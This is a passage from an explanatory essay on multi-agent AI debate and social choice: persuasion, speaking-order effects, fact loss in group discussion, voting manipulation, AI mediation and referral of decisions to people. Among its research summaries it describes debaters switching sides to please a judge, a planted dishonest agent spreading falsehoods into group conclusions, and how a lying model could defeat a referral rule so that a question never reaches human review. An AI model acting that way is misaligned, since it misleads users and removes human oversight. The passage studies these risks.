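A year before their experiment on false scientific beliefs, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debaters on 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated a consistent answer as the model's belief, though they acknowledge that consistency is a fairly weak test.

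Before a debate, one model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description to conflict with that model's belief. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but rarely did so without a description. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

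The models had been told to win, so switching sides was a sensible tactic and doesn't show that their beliefs had changed. Switching matters for training because users would rely on a trained model's opening answer. If the model chose that answer to please the judge, users would be learning about the judge's opinions.

The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not have the described personality. The researchers told it to be objective and used its verdicts to measure how persuasive the debaters were. All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debater believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

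Carro and colleagues take the first of these results as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge, another language model, shared many of the debaters' beliefs. When debaters took turns, the judge chose the same side of a question in 86% of debates on average, whichever models were arguing. A judge choosing at random would score about 61% on this measure. The researchers also think the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot, but they did not measure them. Shared beliefs would explain how arguments that GPT-5 rated lower could still win.

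When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. That speaker could answer everything the first had said and always had the last word. The researchers also ran debates in which both sides wrote each round at the same time, which removes this advantage.

### Answering together or in turn

Order has a different effect in group debate. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. These were the posts that had divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decided who was to blame, gave their reasons and tried to agree within four rounds.

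In one version, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's explanations. The table shows how often they agreed and how often each model changed its first verdict, as shares of all 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed immediately | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
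| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

In the other version, the models answered in turn, and GPT went from being the least likely to change its verdict to the most likely to conform. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT did. That 40% is lower than the rate when neither had seen the other's answer, so Claude seems to have disagreed more after seeing GPT's verdict than it would have on its own.

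The speaking order could also change the group's verdict. Before any discussion, GPT cleared the person who wrote the post in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. When all three answered in turn, with GPT first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer in more than 70% of dilemmas. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

*When Order Matters* (2026) also found that the first speaker had more influence in group debates, on questions that researchers could score for accuracy. A plausible reason for the contrast with Carro and colleagues' judged debates is that group members can conform to the first answer, whereas a judge hears no reply to the last argument.

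Sachdeva and van Nuenen also used a model to label each explanation with up to five of 48 values. GPT appealed more to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to constructive dialogue and empathy. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's appeals to personal liberty. GPT most often adopted empathy and understanding from Claude, though it changed its verdict in only 31 of their 1,000 debates.

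Models that moved from disagreement to agreement also came to cite more similar values. The values may have persuaded them, or a model that had switched sides may have borrowed the other side's justification. The value labels can't show which happened. They are also rough, since a human labeller and the labelling model agreed on only about half of the values that either chose.

### Agreeing while losing facts

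A group may also agree because its members have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 710 everyday moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories about public issues. GPT-5 split each case into short factual statements and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the case. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

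The table shows the share of critical facts that no agent mentioned in the last round, in groups where every agent read all the others.

| Model playing all the agents | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.7% | 28.3% |

Losses reached about 72% in groups where agents read only some of the others' messages. The agents' positions also became more alike from round to round, so minority views were lost as well as facts. Most of the loss came from the discussion, since GPT-4.1 agents that went through three rounds on the news stories without reading one another's messages dropped only 19.2% of the critical facts.

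Models may stop mentioning a fact without forgetting it, and Wan and colleagues accept that a good summary leaves things out, so they asked GPT-5 whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the original case. For the moral dilemmas, GPT-5 judged that they would in 31% of cases after one round and 64.5% after three. The remaining facts also tended to be more general than the omitted ones. A committee discussing the painkiller might keep repeating the 10% risk but stop mentioning that most harmed patients recover. If that fact would have changed Nora's mind, her remaining disagreement with Omar is due to the omission, even though it looks like a dispute about values.

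The researchers also tested how group discussion affected verdicts, using dilemmas that had a widely accepted answer and that a single model had judged correctly. Groups got 19.2% of them wrong. This figure overstates the harm from discussion, because groups could not improve on a perfect score, and the single model might also have made some mistakes on a second attempt.

In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and the set-up, the final majority agreed with what the same model said when asked directly. Telling agents to be stubborn kept them disagreeing but didn't stop facts from being lost. Mixing models from different companies helped more. After three rounds on the news stories, a group of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models still mentioned 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of different GPT versions.

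A dishonest member can exploit these gaps. In one test, the researchers gave a single agent false information about a news story and told it to oppose the others. The false information ended up in 58.9% of the groups' conclusions. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it read the complete article, but in the discussion each honest agent had only part of the story.

### Appealing to many values at once

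AI debaters also combine values differently from people. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared human debates on 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions with debates by five AI systems on the same topics. A model then labelled the arguments with ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, tradition and achievement.

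On average, the human debates drew on 4.9 of the ten values and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearer within individual speeches, where AI debaters spread their appeals across more values. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers appealed mainly to care for others and concern for everyone's welfare. An AI system also appealed to pleasure, conformity, achievement, security, autonomy and excitement. AI debaters generally kept a similar mix of values from one speech to the next, while people changed theirs more.

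The researchers then asked 120 members of university debate teams to rate the debates without knowing who had produced them. These judges found the values in GPT-5.4's debates slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.0 compared with 5.8 out of 7). But they found the human debates more focused in 74% of direct comparisons.

These results describe what the debaters said, not what the models believe, and Li and colleagues don't treat focus as better in itself. They did not test whether the broader speeches changed anyone's mind. A speech that appeals to seven values might reach more judges than one that appeals to two, since each judge is more likely to hear something they care about. It would also give an opponent with limited time more to answer.

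### Reasons or pressure

Debate is supposed to lead a model to change its verdict when it reads a good argument. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models seldom changed their answers, but when they reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, they changed them in 55% to 100% of cases. This pattern fits the idea that arguments were persuading them, although a model that switched for another reason might also report agreement.

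A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to why it changed its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined a small Qwen model's answers before it wrote anything. On ethical frameworks and moral trade-offs, 75% to 78% of the changes caused by debate were fixed once the model had read the other agents' answers. The other agents' reasons may have caused these changes, but the model's own written reasoning could not have, because it came afterward.

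A better test is to keep the reasons the same and vary something that shouldn't matter, and the Reddit debates come close to this. When Claude and GPT answered at the same time, they disagreed on about 34% of dilemmas, and GPT gave up its verdict in only one in eleven of those. When Claude answered first, they disagreed on about 10%, which suggests that GPT went along with Claude in roughly seven out of ten cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Claude's reasons were presumably similar in both versions. The main difference was whether GPT had already given a verdict, so reasons alone can't explain the result.

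Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, suggested positions that models had not favored on 78 moral dilemmas and attributed them to different sources. GPT-4o adopted the suggested position 91% of the time when told the position was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much less affected.

Wang and Koch also gave each model three peers and varied how many of them opposed its view. The more capable models generally kept their position when two of the three peers opposed it, but some changed it when all three did. Wang and Koch call such patterns "inherited rather than rational" because the number of people who hold a view is not evidence for it. That claim is too strong, since agreement among independent and honest people can be evidence. But these peers were copies of the same model defending assigned positions,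 so the number on each side was not evidence about the dilemma, although the model may not have known this.

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favored an answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pushed towards the right one, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when pushed the other way. On moral questions, both figures were 37%.

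This shows that models change moral verdicts without being given a reason, but it is weak evidence that they can't tell good moral advice from bad. Before any pressure, the models matched the test's official moral answers only 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two options. If their first answers were unrelated to the official ones, there is little reason to expect them to follow advice more readily when it agreed with the official ones.

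Some changes of mind may be proper responses to arguments, but order, attribution and numbers also affect the verdict, as Shu found for numbers on factual questions. A change of mind therefore does not by itself show that a debate worked.

### The influence of whoever sets the rules

On a factual question, a developer can compare procedures and keep the one that gives the most correct answers. A moral question offers no such check, so choosing a procedure can amount to choosing a verdict. Someone who wants fewer people blamed could let GPT speak first and Claude last. As with the order of the arguments put to Nora, it is hard to call this manipulation, because in either order every model can argue sincerely and nobody has to hide a fact.

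Discussion alone can change a model's moral judgment. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models whether it was acceptable to harm one person directly for the benefit of more people. Each model answered alone and then discussed the question with one or two copies of itself, which had no new facts to share. All six found the harm more acceptable in a group, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Testing the models only on their own would not have revealed this shift.

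Developers can also use instructions to influence how models argue and what they decide. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that the political views and personality traits assigned to models strongly affected their moral verdicts and how they persuaded one another. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told models to emphasise empathy, appeals to it rose by 20% to 40%. When they told models to value agreement as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. The instructions did not give the researchers full control, since GPT remained the least willing to change its verdicts.

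Whoever keeps the record can also influence a model, since a false note about its previous answer can change its next one. Wang and Koch planted positions in this or a similar way, then argued for the model's original view. Most models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it.

A developer can detect some of this influence by running the same debate in every speaking order and with different instructions. Each version needs several runs because models can give different answers by chance. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each of theirs only once. If the verdict stays the same, whoever chose the order had little effect on it. If it changes, the developer should report the different verdicts, since there is no better reason to treat one as the group's answer than another.

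## Ways of deciding what debate leaves open

Nora and Omar agree that the painkiller seriously harms 10% of patients, but they still disagree about approving it. Their committee has five ways to proceed.

| Option | What goes in | What comes out | Main way to manipulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional answer | The agreed facts and the values in dispute | A verdict for each set of values | Choosing which values to mention |
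| Representative jury | People with different values | A verdict, with the size of the split | Choosing the jurors |
| Vote | Ballots on a list of options | One option | Misreporting preferences or changing the list |
| Mediation | Each side's opinions and objections | A statement both sides accept | Exaggerating objections |
| Referral | The record of the debate | A decision by people | Causing or preventing the referral |

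### Conditional answers

A debate can end with a conditional answer, such as "approve the drug if you accept a 10% risk of serious harm for this much pain relief, and otherwise reject it". Nora and Omar can both agree to this, because it doesn't depend on how much risk each of them would accept. Training with either of them as the judge would therefore reward the same answer. If the answer states the wrong risk, a debater can refute it, for example by showing that the risk is 15%.

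The answer is easy to slant. "If you put caution above suffering" and "if you won't injure one patient in ten" describe the same position, but one makes it sound more attractive than the other. A debater can also leave out a value that would change the verdict, such as special concern for children. The opponent can point out the omission, but each yes-or-no value added to the answer doubles the number of cases. Ten values give 1,024 cases, so someone has to decide which values matter.

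A similar approach is to list several answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest using a voting rule that picks several winners and having a chatbot present them as typical answers to a question. This works well for a person making their own choice, but the committee has to take a single course of action, so it still needs a way to choose.

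### Juries chosen for their values

A jury with varied blind spots can correct factual mistakes, but here the committee wants to measure the jurors' differences. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the decision affects. If it's impractical to ask them all, organisers can draw a representative sample, as they do for citizens' assemblies, or let people elect or appoint representatives. For the painkiller, the jury might include people in constant pain, people at high risk of side effects, and doctors.

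Small juries are unreliable when opinion is close. If 55% of the affected people would approve the drug, a randomly drawn jury of nine rejects it 38% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 16% of the time. Someone who wanted a rejection could secretly draw three juries of nine and have a 76% chance that at least one would reject the drug. Organisers can prevent this by drawing the jury once, in public. They should also report the split, since five votes to four is a much weaker result than nine to none.

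AI jurors would be cheaper than human ones. Conitzer and colleagues describe training a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, then using it to simulate a representative population. But the developer chooses the characteristics, and the predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others. If a jury is open to anyone online, one person can join many times under different names.

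### Votes and the incentive to misreport

There is a good case for majority rule when there are only two options, even if neither is correct. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, notes that majority rule treats voters and options equally and satisfies as many voters as possible. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. However, majority rule gives no extra weight to people with more at stake, such as a patient in constant pain.

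A third option gives voters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Suppose a committee of nine can reject the drug (A), approve it for hospitals only (B) or approve it for general use (C).

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, including Nora | A | B | C |
| Three | B | C | A |
| Two, including Omar | C | B | A |

If everyone votes for their first choice and the option with the most votes wins, A wins with four votes. But if Omar and his ally vote for B, B wins by five votes to four. They both prefer B to A, so they gain by misreporting their first choice.

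The **Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem** shows that no ordinary voting rule removes this problem entirely. If a rule always names one winner without using chance, and at least three options could each win, then either one voter always decides the result or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise or how easily voters can recognise them. Misreporting also doesn't always make the outcome worse. In this example, B would beat A by five votes to four and C by seven to two, so B is arguably the better choice for the group.

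*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether language models exploit such situations. The test has 600 small elections under five voting rules, and misreporting can help in exactly half of them. The model receives its assigned preferences and the other four voters' ballots, then casts its own. Some prompts instruct it to vote sincerely, and others to get the best result it can. A program then checks every possible ballot, at most 120 in each election, to find out whether the model could have done better.

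The paper reports results only for simple programs, so its test doesn't yet show whether language models vote strategically. A program that votes at random improves its outcome in 22% of the elections where misreporting can help, so a model has to beat that figure to show any skill. In the other elections, where misreporting can't help, the random program still casts an insincere ballot 93% of the time. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate votes with limited information. Manipulation was relatively easy for the networks under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, and relatively hard under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option in each round.

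Someone can also influence AI voters without any of them voting strategically. *LLM Voting* (2024) found that the voting method affected the choices of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, two older models, more than it affected people's choices. The order of the options also made a difference, so whoever wrote the ballot could affect the result.

### When discussion makes votes harder to manipulate

Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, argue that discussion can create conditions in which voting works better. List explains one way this could happen. First, people agree on what their disagreement is about, such as how to weigh caution against access to treatment. Next, they agree on how the options line up on that scale. Finally, each person finds a favorite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it. Preferences of this kind are **single-peaked**,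 and people can hold them while still disagreeing about the best option.

The committee's preferences are single-peaked, with the options in the order A, B, C. If each member names a favorite point and the group takes the median (the middle one of the nine), B wins without anyone misreporting. Omar can't move the result towards C by exaggerating, because his favorite is already on that side of the median. If he names A or B instead, the median either stays at B or moves further from C. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that must handle every possible set of preferences.

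The median has a similar advantage over the average when members choose a number. Suppose five members would set the maximum acceptable risk at 5%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 20%. The average is 11.6%, and a member who prefers 5% can lower it to 10.6% by answering 0%. The median is 8% with either answer.

The ballots must also be consistent with the agreed order. Suppose the committee instead asks for full rankings and compares the options in pairs. If Omar and his ally claim to rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four. No option beats both of the others, so the result depends on how the committee breaks the deadlock. The committee can avoid this by asking each member for a single point on the scale.

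Some evidence suggests that discussion has this effect on people. List and several colleagues studied nine Deliberative Polls, in which 130 to 350 randomly chosen members of the public receive balanced briefings and discuss an issue for a weekend. Afterwards, more participants had preferences that fitted a common scale. The effect was larger for people who had learned more. It was also larger for issues on which people had weaker opinions, such as energy supply in Texas, than for issues such as the Australian monarchy. List mentions the less encouraging explanation that participants may simply copy opinion leaders whose preferences already fit the scale.

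The argument fails if the issue has two separate dimensions. Nora and Omar might disagree about the drug's cost as well as its risk, and then there may be no single ordering of the options that fits everyone. A manipulator could bring up a second dimension to break the agreement. People may also misreport their preferences during the discussion. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) concludes that, in groups whose members may have opposing preferences, everyone can be truthful only if each type of member is optimistic that most of the group shares their preferences. Nora and Omar can't both be right about that, and a debate that reveals everyone's position would remove the misplaced optimism.

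### Mediation

A mediator looks for a statement that both sides can accept. In October 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The paper describes an experiment with 5,734 participants that tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Groups of up to five people in the UK each answered a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, by writing a short opinion. The system then worked as follows:

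1. One language model wrote a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
2. A second model predicted how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and selected the best candidates.
4. The participants ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write new statements, and the participants ranked those too.

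The process took about 15 minutes per question. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when participants only read one another's opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later discussion of the system, attributes most of its success to the simulated election. People liked the writing model's statements less without that step.

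The mediator might propose approving the painkiller only for patients whom other drugs have failed, with a review after a year. Nora and Omar might both accept that without changing their limits. But they might also accept a statement that the committee should weigh relief against harm, which wouldn't settle whether to approve the drug. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that larger groups could end up with bland statements like this.

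The system uses rankings partly because people can easily exaggerate how strongly they feel. But members could still manipulate the result through their criticisms. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the statements revised after criticism gave the minority extra weight. A member could therefore gain influence by pretending to hold a minority view or by objecting more strongly than they really felt. The system also did not check participants' factual claims, so it would help to debate those claims first.

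Researchers have since proposed using the system with much larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement, and the system could then combine the tables into ten clusters and the clusters into one group. People could inspect the statements at every level, but whoever assigned the tables would have considerable influence. If every level followed its majority, 216 well-placed people could decide for all 1,000, because six of ten is a majority at each of the three levels (6 × 6 × 6). A summary of so many opinions is hard to check, and debate between AI systems is one suggested way of finding errors in it.

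Participants in the 2024 experiment never spoke to one another. This may have made them more candid, but it gave them little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. For the committee, that could mean having the system draft a compromise for Nora and Omar to discuss in person.

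### Referring the question to people

A system can also decline to decide, but it is hard to know when it should, because models in a group debate often agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a method called conformal social choice. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question, and each gives a probability for every answer. The method averages these probabilities and keeps every answer whose average exceeds a threshold. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

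The researchers set the threshold using practice questions with known answers. They score each question by subtracting the average probability of the right answer from 1, so a higher score means the models did worse. With 99 practice questions and a target of 95%, they take the 95th-lowest score and set the threshold at 1 minus that score. The right answer to a new question of the same kind then has, on average, at least a 95% chance of staying on the list. This holds even if the models are overconfident, because their overconfidence also affects the practice scores used to set the threshold. The guarantee applies to the list of answers left after a number of rounds fixed in advance. It doesn't mean that when only one answer is left, that answer is right 95% of the time.

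On physics questions, the threshold after the last round was 2.7%. Suppose the three models give answer A probabilities of 99%, 98% and 91%, and answer B 1%, 1% and 7%. All three choose A, but B averages 3%, which is above the threshold, so the question goes to a person.

The researchers tested the method on 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects. The models ended up unanimous but wrong on 586 of them, and the method would have referred 81.9% of those to people. It would also have referred 31.9% of the questions on which the models were unanimous and right. Results varied widely by subject:

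| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers referred | Unanimous right answers referred |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The method left people with almost all the work in law and caught few of the shared mistakes in mathematics. A simpler rule, which referred every question on which the leading answer averaged less than 95%, worked about as well overall. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors but also referred 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The method's advantages over this rule are its guarantee and the short list it gives the reviewer.

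One dishonest model could manipulate the referral. In physics, it could force a referral by giving a wrong answer a probability of 9%, which adds 3 points to that answer's average. It could also prevent a referral. In mathematics, where the threshold was 26%, both answers should go to a person if two honest models give A 65% and B 35%. But if the dishonest model gives A 100%, B's average falls to 23% and the system acts on A. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that behaves well on the practice questions and lies later.

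The method also can't detect disputes about values. It needs practice questions with right answers, and whether a 10% risk is acceptable has no right answer. Models that share a developer's values might all confidently approve the drug, so the question would never be referred. A developer therefore needs a separate rule for these cases, such as referring any question on which a representative jury splits. The rule should also cover what happens in the meantime, since delay favors Nora. The people who receive the question still need a way to decide it, such as a vote or a compromise.

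### Social choice in AI alignment

**Social choice theory** is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should use it because a system that reflects more people's views would be fairer, overlook less and be more widely accepted. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026) add that developers already combine preferences whenever they train one model on conflicting feedback, usually without saying how.

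Ordinary training on human feedback behaves much like a Borda count. In an idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the learned scores rank answers exactly as a Borda count would. A Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

Adding near-duplicate options can easily distort a Borda count. Suppose five people prefer rejecting the drug and four prefer approving it. An option gets one point from each person for every option they rank below it, so rejection wins five points to four. Now someone adds a reworded version of "approve", and everyone ranks it just below the original. Rejection gets ten points and the original "approve" gets 13, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models readily produce many versions of one answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Under a rule that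 counts only first choices, duplicates can instead hurt an option by splitting its supporters' votes.

Training by debate still requires combining preferences. If the same nine people judged the debates and the reward were their share of the votes, arguing for rejection would earn 5/9 and arguing for approval 4/9. Training would push the model towards always opposing the drug, so a narrow majority among the judges could become a firm position in the model. One alternative is to train several reward models that represent different views. Another is to adapt a model to each user, though Halpern and colleagues warn that this could reinforce what users already believe.

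The main objection is that choosing the voters, the options and the voting rule is itself a value judgment. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The Borda count picks C. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, disregards that narrow majority and picks B. Anyone who knew the preferences in advance could get any of the three results by choosing the rule.

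The choice of voters is just as important. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) suggest that a system should answer to the people it affects, so a local government's system should follow local opinion. But the people affected by the painkiller could be just the patients, or also their families and everyone who pays for their treatment. Small children and animals can't vote, so someone has to speak for them. Voting on who may vote doesn't solve the problem, because someone must first choose the voters for that vote. Konya and colleagues accept that any collective decision needs a rule for combining preferences, but don't say which rule is right.

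This objection is correct, but it applies equally when a developer alone writes the model's values. Social choice theory at least makes the choices visible, so other people can challenge them. Developers can make manipulation harder by fixing the voters, options and rule before they know which side each choice would help. They can also count the same ballots under several rules to see whether the winner changes. In the committee of nine, B wins under the Borda count and in every head-to-head vote, and loses only when members each vote for a single option. Among the 23 voters, the winner depends on the rule, so a developer who reported only one result would be hiding the effect of their choice of rule.
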